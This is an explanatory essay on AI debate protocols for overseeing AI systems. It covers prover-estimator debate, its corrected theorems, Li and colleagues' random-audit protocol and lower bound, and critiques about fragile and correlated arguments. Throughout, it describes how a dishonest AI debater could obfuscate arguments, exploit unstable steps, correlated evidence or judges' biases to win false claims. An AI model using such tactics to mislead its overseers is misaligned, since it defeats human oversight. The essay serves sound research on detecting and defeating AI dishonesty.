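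In the human experiments, Bob could say how unsure he was, but he still had to guess which branch to dispute. Under the new rules, he only has to say how unsure he is. If neither debater knows where the flaw is, Alice can't show that his doubt is misplaced, so she gets almost no reward.

The June 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it, using a different stability condition.

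### A debate, round by round

Before the debate, the designers fix the number of rounds d, the number of subclaims per round q, and the stability bound ρ. A step of an argument meets the bound if errors of at most e in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims shift the probability of the claim by at most ρ × e. With ρ = 2, errors of five percentage points on the subclaims shift the probability of the claim by at most ten points.

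In the corrected version, the debate runs as follows. Whatever Alice earns, Bob loses.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives a probability p that the right answer is yes. A random draw that neither debater controls comes out "yes" with probability p, and Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
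3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for every combination of true and false.
4. Another random draw picks one of these combinations, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict v on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she earns (v − p)/ρ^k, where k is d in the first round and falls by one each round. If she said "too high", she earns (p − v)/ρ^k. "About right" earns nothing.
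5. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's overall probability that it is true becomes the new p, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until d rounds are over.
6. Alice says whether the last p is too low or too high, and a person judges the remaining claim. Alice earns v − p or p − v in full, where v is now the person's answer.

Step 4 compares the probability Bob gave a claim with the probability implied by his later distribution over its subclaims. Suppose he gave the claim a 30% chance, but under his distribution it is true half the time. He has contradicted himself by 20 percentage points, so Alice gains 0.2/ρ^k on average if she said 30% was too low and loses the same amount if she said it was too high. She has to choose a direction before she sees his distribution, so she can't wait for a contradiction and then point it out.

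The last step also guards against Alice. The remaining claim is about a small part of her proof, and a copy of her that has seen none of the debate supplies that part. Her answers at the bottom of the tree must therefore all come from one consistent proof, much as cross-examination forced her to keep to one meaning of "the iceberg".

### One false subclaim in ten

Suppose again that a program crashes, so both debaters know it has a bug. Alice still claims that the code is correct, and she splits this claim into ten subclaims, one for each function. One function is faulty, and neither debater has any idea which.

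Bob first says that the claim has no chance of being true. When he sees the ten subclaims, he puts 10% on each of the ten combinations in which exactly one is false. The claim is false in all ten combinations, so he hasn't contradicted himself. Overall, he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true.

Alice now picks a subclaim, which is probably true. If it is, Bob's 90% estimate is off by 0.1, or 1/q. If a person judged that subclaim straight away, saying "too low" would gain Alice 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and lose her 0.9 in the tenth, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" would reverse the signs and also average to zero.

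In another round, Alice can split the function into ten blocks of code, and again nobody knows which block would be faulty. Bob puts 90% on all ten blocks being correct and 1% on each of the combinations in which exactly one is faulty, which matches the 90% he gave the function. Each block then has a 99% chance of being correct, so if Alice picks a correct block, he is off by only 0.01, or 1/q². After d rounds of this, his error is 1/q^d. Alice can keep obfuscating, but each round she is betting at fair odds on a smaller error.

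Bob needs the joint distribution for this, just as the human debaters needed to condition their probabilities on earlier claims. If he treated the ten 90% chances as independent, they would multiply to 35%, contradicting his first estimate of zero, and Alice could earn reward from the difference. With the joint distribution, he can say he is certain that one of the functions is faulty but has no idea which.

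The judge doesn't have to decide whether this doubt is justified, because Alice will gain from doubt she knows is unjustified.

### The corrected theorem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their guarantees for questions x drawn from a fixed distribution. Write L(x) for the right answer, A(x) for Alice's answer and V(x) for her total payoff. Every step of an honest argument must be stable with bound ρ, and Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Let γ be the share of questions on which the stability condition fails, and suppose that the second condition fails on at most the same share.

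Completeness (Theorem 6.1) then holds in this form. There is a strategy for Alice such that, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions,

E[V(x)] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1),

where E is the average over the random draws in the debate. This is true against every Bob, however much computing power he has.

For soundness, pick any strategy for Alice, honest or not. There is a Bob of limited size for whom

E[V(x)] ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

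where the average now also runs over the questions, and η is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. Soundness doesn't require stable arguments or answerable subclaims. Alice can choose the most fragile and obscure argument she likes, and this Bob still holds her to the bound.

Together, the two bounds give Alice a higher expected reward for honesty. An Alice who is right on every question can earn 1/ρ^(d+1) on average if the conditions always hold, and an Alice who is right on 90% of questions earns at most nine tenths of that, plus η. With ρ = 2 and ten rounds, an honest Alice is guaranteed 1/2048 on average, and an Alice who is always wrong earns at most η. The difference is small but much larger than random search would give. If Bob picked at random among five subclaims in each of ten rounds, he would reach a single false leaf in one debate in 9.8 million.

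### Why an honest Alice gets paid

The rewards grow as the debate goes on. With ρ = 2 and two rounds, Alice can earn 1/8 from the first draw, up to 1/4 in round one, up to 1/2 in round two and up to 1 when a person judges. Her honest strategy is to answer everything correctly and always pick the subclaim where Bob's probability is furthest from the truth.

Suppose Alice defends a true claim and Bob, hoping to cheat her, gives it only a 60% chance. His 40-point error gains him 0.05 on the first draw, because it lowers her average reward from 0.125 to 0.075. After that, he must either correct himself or lie about the subclaims too. A stable step can at most double his errors, so he can avoid a contradiction by being 20 points off on the subclaims and 10 points off in the next round. The table assumes the worst case for Alice, in which every step doubles his errors.

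| Bob starts telling the truth | His errors, in points | What Alice earns |
|---|---|---|
| after the first split | 40, then 0 | 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 in round one |
| after the second split | 40, 20, then 0 | 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 in round two |
| never | 40, 20, 10 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 when a person judges |

Bob loses 0.1 whenever he stops, twice what he saved. Making larger errors on the subclaims doesn't help him either. If he is 30 points off on them, Alice can lose 0.05 in round one, but she then gets 0.15 in round two when his estimates become accurate again. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, and his errors can shrink by at most the same factor, so the smaller errors at most offset the higher stakes. Bob's best reply to an honest Alice is to be honest too, and she then earns exactly 1/ρ^(d+1).

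### Estimates that Alice can't beat

Soundness is the harder half to prove. In the crash example, Bob only had to divide by ten, but Alice can choose subclaims with much more complicated patterns. Some may be easy to answer and others impossible, and whether one is true may depend on the others. Bob can't be expected to know the true answers, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that he can give probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the true answers.

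A weather forecaster is in a similar position. Suppose he says every day that there is a 30% chance of rain, and it rains on 30% of days. Somebody who knows nothing more about the weather can't make money betting against him at those odds, but somebody who has noticed that it rains more often when the wind is from the west can, until the forecaster accounts for the wind too. Once he has accounted for every pattern his opponents can detect, none of them can make money betting against him, even though he still doesn't know whether it will rain tomorrow.

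Formally, a test is a small program that takes the question, Bob's probabilities and a set of answers to the subclaims, and returns a number between −1 and 1. It may call Alice as a subroutine. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, up to δ, if every such test's average result on the true answers differs by less than δ from its average result on answers drawn at random from his distribution.

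The proof takes a fixed Alice and builds Bob for her. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If some test can tell his answers from the true ones, he shifts his probabilities a little in the direction the test reveals. He repeats this until no test works. This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method of making many small corrections, and known results about it put a limit on the number of corrections he needs. The limit depends on δ and the number of subclaims, but not on how hard the subclaims are to answer or how many weights Alice's neural network has. The finished Bob only has to repeat the corrections, each of which he can compute by calling Alice.

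Alice's rewards are themselves tests of this kind. In each round, the verdict comes from answers drawn from Bob's distribution. Replacing them with the true answers changes her average reward by less than δ, since otherwise her reward would be a test that tells the two apart. After the replacement, she is betting on whether the true answer is above or below Bob's p. But p came from his distribution in the previous round, and her choice of subclaim and direction is one of the tests that distribution had to pass. This bet therefore also earns her less than δ, so she can't make more than 2δ per round. Her only other reward comes from the first draw and depends on how often her answer is right.

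Nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers to the subclaims, and finding them can take exponential time. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find it, or a close approximation, by other means.

Bob also needs access to what Alice knows, which the proof gives him by letting him call her. If she knew which function was faulty and he didn't, she could pick it, say that his 90% was too high and get a reward of 0.9 for exposing the flaw in her own argument. Using similar models for the two debaters should prevent this, but Irving warns in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. Any result of this kind needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows."

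Consistent human mistakes remain a problem, as in doubly-efficient debate. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the same post, imagined judges who rate pleasant-sounding claims as probable and unpleasant-sounding ones as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to make the judges' answers conflict. Bob then has to disagree with either the judges or himself, and he loses money either way. Irving agreed that systematic errors could break the method, since they could make the answer unsafe even if people evaluated the whole tree.

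### How large Bob has to be

The corrected bound on Bob's size is of the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question and each unit of size may include a call to Alice. The powers of 2 come from the joint distribution. With q subclaims there are 2^q combinations of true and false, the cost of the corrections grows with the square of that number, and writing out the whole distribution multiplies it by 2^q once more.

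| Subclaims per round, q | Combinations, 2^q | q × 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 |
| 5 | 32 | 163,840 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,737,418,240 |

Going from five subclaims to ten makes this factor about 65,000 times larger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant that doesn't grow with the length of the question. This is awkward because an argument usually becomes more stable when it rests on more pieces of evidence, and each additional piece multiplies the bound by at least eight.

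The factor 1/η² can be even larger. To penalize Alice for being wrong on a fraction ε of questions, η must be at most about ε/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 2, ten rounds and ε = 1%, 1/η² is about 42 billion. With five subclaims per round, the whole bound is roughly 7 × 10^17 times n, while the tree has fewer than ten million leaves, so checking every leaf would take much less work. The protocol takes less work than an exhaustive search only for much larger trees and, by this bound, only if ρ² is smaller than q.

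Brown-Cohen and colleagues' claim that Bob needs effort "comparable" to Alice's describes how his effort grows. In their setting the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n, which keeps ρ^d, and therefore Bob's effort, polynomial in n. This is an advance on the older recursive debates, in which an honest Bob might have to factor a 617-digit number. Its practical usefulness is less clear. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the 2025 safety case sketch, asked Barnes whether she doubted the result because small Bobs of this theoretical kind were "too weak to be practically relevant". But the bound covers every possible Alice, and Bob may need far less effort against a particular one, as he did when he only had to divide by ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much of the effort is unavoidable.

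### Alice has to commit first

Soundness guarantees a good Bob for each Alice, but the right Bob may depend on the Alice. A Bob that has allowed for every pattern one Alice can detect may be easy to exploit for an Alice who detects others. The order of play therefore matters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the outcome of training as a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader and Bob as follower. Alice commits to a strategy, Bob sees it and gives the best reply, and Alice's strategy is the one that does best given that reply.

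Theorem 6.2 concerns approximate equilibria, in which neither player could do better by more than a small amount. Suppose nearly all questions have stable arguments with answerable subclaims. If this possible gain is below ε/ρ^(d+1), and Bob is large enough for an η of the same size, Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly, or more than 95% when ε = 1%.

To meet this condition, training would have to bring both debaters extremely close to the best they could do. With ρ = 2 and ten rounds, ε/ρ^(d+1) is about five millionths, in a game where a single human judgement can be worth up to 1.

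Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, regard the need for a Stackelberg equilibrium as a weakness. They expect training to be more stable and tractable when a player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does, than when Bob's best strategy depends, perhaps in complicated ways, on Alice's.

For experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a Bob who has caught up with her. They also recommend giving the two debaters different jobs, whereas most earlier experiments gave them the same one. They suggest getting Bob's probabilities by sampling a language model repeatedly or from the probabilities it assigns to its next word. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained a small model in roughly this way, with five updates to the estimator for each update to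 the prover, but did not get truthful debaters.

The theory offers a useful check on whether training has worked, based on Alice's average payoff. If the honest arguments are too fragile, or she can't answer their subclaims, her payoff should fall below the level that honest play would earn. But the check depends on Bob being well trained. A dishonest Alice facing a badly trained Bob could earn more than an honest Alice would against a good one, so training could appear to have worked when it hadn't.

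### Averages, and true claims that lose

The guarantee applies to many questions taken together. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 similar pull requests contain a bug that neither debater can detect. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being correct, which is the best anyone in his position can do. Alice calls all of them correct and is right 900 times. Her payoff reflects that rate, but nobody looking at a single debate could tell whether its pull request was faulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the payoffs push the debaters towards being right, not that the judge can tell who is right on every question.

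This matters less in training, which uses many debates, than it would in a court. It matters more when a few questions carry most of the risk, because a guarantee that at most 5% of answers are wrong still allows the most dangerous errors to be among them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe an average-case analysis is necessary, but Li and colleagues have since given a different protocol that works on each question separately, for the same class of problems.

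The protocol also rejects true claims if the only arguments for them are unstable. Suppose Alice's program has no bug, and she defends it with the same argument as before, which requires all ten functions, and all ten blocks in each, to be correct. Bob can reply as he did when the program was faulty. He gives the claim no chance of being true, puts 10% on each combination with one faulty function, and later gives each block a 99% chance of being correct. He never contradicts himself, and when a person confirms that the last block is correct, Alice earns only 0.01. With ρ = 2 and two rounds, a stable argument would have earned her at least 0.125.

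The designers could admit her argument by setting ρ to 10, since an error in any one of the ten subclaims is enough to change the verdict. But the reward they can promise an honest Alice would then fall to 1/10^(d+1). For a tree with six levels, that is one in ten million, which is lower than random search's one in a million.

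## Which arguments are robust enough, and why the limit is firm

Raising the stability bound ρ lets more fragile arguments win but makes lies much harder to catch. In October 2026, Li and colleagues used this trade-off to design a simpler protocol and proved that no protocol can do much better under the usual assumptions about human judgement.

### What ρ measures

Their main example is an AI agent that has carried out a research project in the social sciences. Alice claims that one of the agent's statistical assumptions is justified. The debaters have agreed that the assumption is justified if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so Alice has 99 subclaims, one for each.

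Write f for the agreed rule, which turns the 99 answers into a verdict, and z* for the right answers. Bob's estimate is a joint distribution D over the possible combinations of answers. The step is ρ-stable if, for every D,

P[f(z) ≠ f(z*)] ≤ ρ × maxᵢ P[zᵢ ≠ zᵢ*],

where z is a combination drawn from D. The left side is the chance that D gives the wrong verdict, and the maximum on the right is D's largest error on any single subclaim. So ρ limits how wrong Bob can be about the claim while staying close to the truth on every subclaim.

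Suppose first that the rule is a conjunction, so the claim is true only if the subclaims from all 99 papers are true, and suppose they all are. Bob can pick one paper at random and call its subclaim false. He is then wrong about each subclaim with probability only 1/99, but his verdict on the claim is always wrong, so ρ is 99.

Now suppose the rule is a majority vote and 66 of the 99 subclaims are true. The verdict changes only if at least 17 of the 66 become false, since that leaves fewer than 50. If Bob picks 17 of the 66 at random and judges them false, his verdict is always wrong, but his chance of being wrong about any one of the 66 is 17/66, or about 26%. Here ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 are true, a single change reverses the vote, and ρ is 50.

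To show that Bob can't do better than this, one needs a quantity from query complexity, the study of how many pieces of the input an algorithm has to look up. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed together, change the verdict. The *fractional block sensitivity* of the rule f at the answers z is

fbs_z(f) = max Σ_B w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 and Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

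Each sensitive block B gets a weight. For each subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it can add up to at most 1. The aim is to make the total weight of all the blocks as large as possible.

The smallest ρ for which a step is stable equals this best total, R. Suppose Bob chooses a block with probability proportional to its weight and reverses it. His verdict is always wrong, but he is off by at most 1/R on each subclaim, so ρ must be at least R. Conversely, if Bob's distribution is off by at most e on every subclaim, dividing its probabilities for the sensitive blocks by e gives weights that satisfy the constraint. Their total can't exceed R, so the chance of a wrong verdict can't exceed R × e.

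*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes this as packing blocks, and pairs it with a second problem, which is to put as little total weight as possible on the subclaims while giving every sensitive block a total of at least 1. According to *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026), Tal proved in 2013 that the two problems always have the same answer. In the vote with 66 true subclaims, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, because every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. The total is 66/17, which confirms the figure above.

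Complexity theorists care about this quantity because it measures how much checking a verdict needs. Suppose someone gives a checker all 99 answers but may be lying. To confirm a majority with certainty, the checker must look up 50 answers. A checker who picks at random and accepts some risk of error needs a number of look-ups on the order of ρ, which is only about four if 66 papers support the claim. For the conjunction, random checking saves almost nothing. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) discusses this link between random checking and fractional block sensitivity.

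The value of ρ also depends on which answer a debater defends. A debater arguing that a conjunction is false only has to name one false subclaim. The verdict then changes only if that subclaim turns out to be true, so ρ is 1. This makes "this program has a bug" much easier to defend than "this program has no bugs", provided somebody can find the bug.

### What the 2026 correction changed

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' June 2025 preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which are Bob's probabilities for each subclaim given the answers to the subclaims before it. The July 2026 version instead uses marginal probabilities, which are his probabilities for each subclaim without being given the answers to any others.

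If all ten functions in the earlier program are correct, Bob can dishonestly say that exactly one is faulty and that it is equally likely to be any of them. His marginal probability that each function is correct is then 90%, which is off by only ten points. But given that the first nine are correct, he has to say that the tenth is certainly faulty, which is off by 100 points. The 2025 definition considered only estimates whose conditional errors were all small, so it put no limit on what Bob could achieve with this estimate, which lets him defeat a true conjunctive argument.

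The definitions also give very different results for votes. Suppose 66 of 99 subclaims are true and Bob is off by at most five percentage points on each. If this limit applies to his conditional probabilities, his errors can't cluster much, so the chance of 17 or more errors is below one in a million. If it applies only to his marginal probabilities, he can arrange for 17 errors to occur together, which can make his verdict wrong up to 19% of the time.

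The corrected definition therefore allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors, so ρ can never be below 1 if any set of changes could reverse the verdict. Bob can answer everything correctly 95% of the time and reverse every answer in a sensitive block the other 5%, so both those answers and his verdict are wrong 5% of the time. The June 2025 version required ρ to be less than 1, so every step of the argument shrank the errors below it. Under the corrected definition, a step can at best pass them on unchanged.

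### Letting Bob reject fragile steps

The protocol of Li and colleagues doesn't require anyone to estimate probabilities. The debaters first agree on a rule, a depth d and a limit ρ, and Alice answers the main question. Each round then runs as follows.

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each one is true or false. Under the agreed rule, her answers must give the verdict she is defending, or she loses.
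2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at Alice's answers. If it is above ρ, her argument is too fragile and she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using the weights that the linear program gives him. The debate continues on that subclaim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave.

After d rounds, a person judges the subclaim that remains. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

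The weights matter when some subclaims are more important than others. Suppose Alice's claim requires that a certain dataset is genuine and that a majority of the 99 papers support it. She says the dataset is genuine and 66 papers are supportive. One lie about the dataset would make her claim false, but it would take 17 lies about the papers. If Bob picked uniformly from the 67 subclaims she calls true, he would pick the dataset only 1.5% of the time. The linear program gives the dataset a weight of 1 and each paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 83/17, or about 4.9. Bob therefore picks the dataset with probability 17/83, about 20%, and each of the 66 papers with probability 1/83. Whichever way Alice lies, he has at least a 20% chance of picking a lie.

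To prove that this works in general, suppose Alice is defending a false answer and her split passes both checks. If all her answers to the subclaims were right, the rule would give the right verdict, but it gives the wrong one. So some of her answers are wrong, and correcting them would change the verdict, which makes them a sensitive block. By construction, every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1, and the total weight of all the subclaims is at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

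Alice then has to defend a false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. If she fails a check along the way, she loses immediately. If she is still defending a false answer after d rounds, the person disagrees with her and she loses then. The probability that one of these happens is at least ρ^−d, so Bob catches a lie about the main question with at least that probability.

If an honest Alice has an argument in which every step is within the limit and she can answer every subclaim, she wins every debate. Bob's choices can't make her lose, because all her answers are true.

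### Three trees with 970,299 leaves

Suppose the debate has three rounds, and each round splits every claim into 99 subclaims. The full tree then has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. The table shows the three examples applied to every step of the tree.

| Every step of the argument | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 66 of 99 true | 3.9 | 59 | 174 |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 true | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 |
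| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

In the first case, 174 debates replace a search of nearly a million leaves. Each debate requires one human judgement and 297 answers from Alice. In the last case, checking every leaf once would take a third as many human judgements as the protocol, because repeated random debates often end on the same leaf.

The middle case, where 50 of the 99 papers are enough, doesn't help either. A judge could ignore the leaves below the other 49 papers and check only the 50³ = 125,000 leaves that Alice relies on, instead of all 970,299. But if Alice relies on only 50 papers, all 50 must hold, so a bare majority is in practice a conjunction of 50 subclaims.

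Splitting a conjunction into smaller steps doesn't make it easier to check. If each claim splits into two halves that must both be true, ρ is only 2, but the tree needs twenty levels to reach a million leaves, and 2^20 is again about a million. The difficulty depends on ρ^d, which combines how fragile each step is (ρ) with the number of levels (d).

The protocol also needs Alice to be very accurate. In the first case, a liar who does as well as possible loses about 3 of the 174 debates. An honest Alice who gets 1.7% of the final subclaims wrong would lose as many. If she gets only 0.1% wrong, she still has a 16% chance of losing at least one. A larger ρ or a deeper tree brings the liar's rate of losing closer to zero, so Alice would have to be even more accurate.

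### What the new protocol gains

Prover-estimator debate covers the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, while the new guarantee applies to each question separately. If Alice calls a faulty pull request correct, she loses at least one in ρ^d debates about that pull request, so repeating the debate enough times will expose the false claim.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, whereas Bob's best strategy in prover-estimator debate depends on Alice's. In the new protocol, Bob needs only the rule and Alice's answers. He doesn't have to know what Alice knows, and the proof holds however much computing power she has. Even if she has spotted a flaw that he would never notice, he is just as likely to land on it.

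The new protocol can also split a claim into more subclaims. The published bound on Bob's size in prover-estimator debate grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, so splitting a claim 99 ways is infeasible. In the new protocol, Bob can work out the weights for a 99-way vote by hand. The rule still has to be fairly simple, because with a complicated one he might have to consider up to 2^99 possible blocks.

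An honest Bob needs so little knowledge that he doesn't have to be an AI system. A short script could solve the linear program and draw a random number in his place, and the judge could run it. The new protocol is therefore close to a random audit of a single prover, like the one Chen and colleagues designed for robust computations. That audit samples every answer with equal probability. Li and colleagues describe this as a special case of their own condition, though the two frameworks differ in other ways.

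This makes the protocol much simpler but gives up the original reason for using a second debater, that a capable opponent could point straight to the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that people can trust an argument only if random search would find its flaws. The new protocol forces Alice to make arguments of that kind and then searches them at random.

### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

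The lower bound in the October 2026 paper shows that a cleverer search wouldn't help. Li and colleagues treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker that sees the entire argument tree, can talk to Alice without restriction, and can choose each question to the human-judgement oracle based on earlier answers. The only limit is that it can ask the oracle at most m questions.

Suppose every step of the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the right answers. Li and colleagues prove that, for any such checker, changing some of the oracle's answers can reverse the verdict on the main claim while changing the checker's probability of accepting the claim by at most m × ρ^−d.

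The proof finds a set of answers that the checker rarely asks about. If the checker spreads its questions over 99 subclaims that must all be true, at least one subclaim gets no more than 1/99 of them. More generally, for any rule, some sensitive block gets at most 1/ρ of the questions, however the checker divides them. The proof selects such a block at the top of the tree, then another inside each of its members, and so on down to the leaves. The selected leaves get at most ρ^−d of the checker's questions on average. Changing their answers would reverse the main verdict, but the checker can't notice the change unless it asks about one of those leaves.

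For the checker to be right at least 95% of the time whichever set of answers is real, m must be at least 0.9 × ρ^d. In the three examples, the minimum is 53 questions for the votes with 66 true subclaims, 112,500 for the bare majorities and 873,270 for the conjunctions. The protocol's 174 debates are within a small factor of the minimum. Li and colleagues note that earlier work on composed Boolean functions implies a bound of the same order, but their version covers a debate with an adaptive checker and a dishonest Alice.

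The questions counted in this bound include Bob's, so somebody has to go through all the leaves of the tree. In a doubly-efficient debate, Bob does this to find out which leaf to dispute, and the judge then needs only one human judgement about the entire tree.

The limit depends on two main assumptions. The first is that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn an answer is to ask. This excludes a Bob who has learned enough about the subject to recognise a false subclaim without consulting the oracle. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or the limits on Alice's own computing power.

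The second assumption is that every leaf is a different question. If all 99 leaves of a conjunction were the same question, one answer would settle the entire claim. Real arguments fall somewhere in between. A program may call one library function in hundreds of places, and checking that function once would settle something about every call. The bound is too pessimistic for arguments with a lot of repetition.

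The lower bound also applies to a particular tree. It shows that a fragile argument takes a lot of work to check, but there may be a less fragile argument for the same conclusion. For example, Alice's argument about RSA-2048 is about as fragile as possible, but a primality test settles the question without it.

### Whether more evidence can repair a fragile argument

Theorem 8.3 of the June 2025 preprint gave a way to make any argument stable if enough independent pieces of evidence supported each human judgement in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. His method was to make many copies of each part, take a majority vote among them, and pass only the result to the next level.

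Suppose a step needs ten subclaims to be true, and the evidence for each is wrong 1% of the time. The step then fails about 10% of the time. Repeating it 99 times with fresh evidence and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of failure to far below one in a billion. The next level therefore starts with almost no error, and errors don't build up across levels.

This works only if the pieces of evidence fail independently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that asking the judge more questions can't establish independence, and that people have to do so "via other means." They also pointed out that if the evidence isn't independent, the vote may give a different answer from the original argument, so a false claim could win, in addition to some true claims being lost.

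*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* works out how badly a shared blind spot can affect the vote. For example, 99 studies might all rely on one dataset, which has a 1% chance of being corrupt. Each study is wrong 1% of the time, just as it would be if the studies were independent, so checking them one by one reveals nothing unusual. But when one is wrong, they all are, so the vote also fails 1% of the time, and adding more studies based on the same dataset doesn't change that.

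Weaker correlations also limit how much a vote can achieve. If every pair of errors has a correlation of c, then k votes are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, no number of votes is equivalent to more than 100 independent ones. Alice may also be able to choose what the evidence has in common, and the judge doesn't know where to look.

According to its author, this critique formalises a problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already raised, and nobody who works on debate had checked it. Its central argument is simple and holds up. For a fixed error rate, though, Alice does better if only 50 of the 99 studies fail together than if all of them do, since 50 are enough to reverse the vote. If each study is wrong 1% of the time, this can happen up to 1.98% of the time.

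One suggested partial defence is for the judge to estimate the correlation from many past debates with the same prover, and to distrust votes if the correlation is too high. Alice could get around this by building up a good record first.

The July 2026 version no longer contains Theorem 8.3, so the critique doesn't affect the current theorems. The corrected definition already allows for correlated errors. For a unanimous vote of 99, ρ is 99/50, or 1.98, so an error of 1% on each study can make the verdict wrong at most 1.98% of the time, which matches the worst case just described.

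But voting no longer repairs a conjunctive argument, because Alice can again put all her false answers under one subclaim. A claim that needs ten subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. Replacing each subclaim with a vote among 99 pieces of evidence, all favourable, raises the ρ of the combined argument to 990/50, or 19.8.

A second argument for the same conclusion doesn't lower ρ either. Suppose Alice has two separate ten-step arguments, either of which would be enough. If her conclusion is false, each argument must contain at least one false step, but it may contain only one, and Bob still has to find it among ten. This limits Barnes's suggestion that honest debaters could use more independent lines of evidence. Extra evidence makes an argument more robust if each piece is easy to check by itself. A second long chain of reasoning adds little protection under this measure, even if the chance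 that both chains are wrong is very small.

### How often real arguments are stable

Neither protocol helps if most true claims have only fragile arguments, and researchers disagree about how likely that is. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe, relies on a protocol that needs stability.

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, but did not think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods. She also called the preprint's title, which describes the work as avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading". Her main point was that the protocol doesn't solve the 2020 examples, because an honest debater with a long and fragile argument still loses.

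Barnes acknowledged that there may usually be a compact and stable argument for anything the debaters know. She thought exceptions were easy to find but might be rare. Pfau replied that the result should still matter to most people who knew about the problem, because they might not have realised that it affected only completeness. Anyone who had believed that obfuscated arguments would always let dishonest debaters win would learn something new from a proof that an honest Bob can stop them.

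Brown-Cohen and Irving largely agree with Barnes on the facts. They write in their post that they have found one route to stability but have not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving also accepted her call for more experiments. The three disagree mostly about how much a guarantee of soundness is worth when nobody knows how many true claims it will exclude.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to demand stability when the evidence is a matter of judgement. In a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, researchers often drop one study at a time and trust the conclusion less if it changes. Li and colleagues similarly write that "one should be very suspicious of any argument that is highly sensitive" to individual pieces of evidence when each piece depends on fuzzy human judgement.

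This is convincing for the 99 papers, because if 50 support an assumption and 49 don't, a careful reader would call the evidence inconclusive. It is much less convincing for software, mathematics and contracts, where an argument may depend on every step and each step may be nearly certain. Barnes's physics arguments were more like these.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could support a pull request with many tests, so that the case for it doesn't depend on any single one. This works for the claim that the code usually behaves as intended, but not for the claim that it contains no security hole, because 98 out of 99 tests can pass while the last one reveals a fatal flaw. The rule for combining the subclaims has to give the right verdict on the main claim whenever the subclaims are judged correctly, and a majority vote doesn't do that here. Alice can often find a more robust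 argument by defending a weaker claim, but in safety work people may need the stronger one.

Arguments about some ordinary facts are also fragile. A commenter on the 2025 post gave the example of whether the largest person in the world is male. With billions of people, a very small overall difference in size between men and women could make the answer almost certainly yes or almost certainly no. If an argument starts from the chance that a random man is larger than a random woman, its conclusion would therefore flip abruptly when that chance is around 50%.

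Besides being stable, an honest argument has to be short enough to debate and made of subclaims that Alice can answer. Irving pointed out that one could make any computation stable by rewriting it with polynomials, which spread a single error over nearly every point. But both debaters might then be unable to answer the subclaims.

Pfau proposed a way to measure how often people can find such arguments. Two debaters see a proof in a textbook and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem, while the judge sees only the debate. The dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue from a sense of which proof would be more natural in a textbook. Pfau thinks research advice often depends on this kind of taste, and says it is unclear what independent evidence for it would look like.

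## Remedies that do not rely on debate alone

Barnes and Christiano hypothesized that knowledge broadly comes from either step-by-step reasoning, as in a proof, or patterns learned from many examples. Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning, but much of an AI system's knowledge may come only from patterns, as when a physicist senses that one approach is messier than another.

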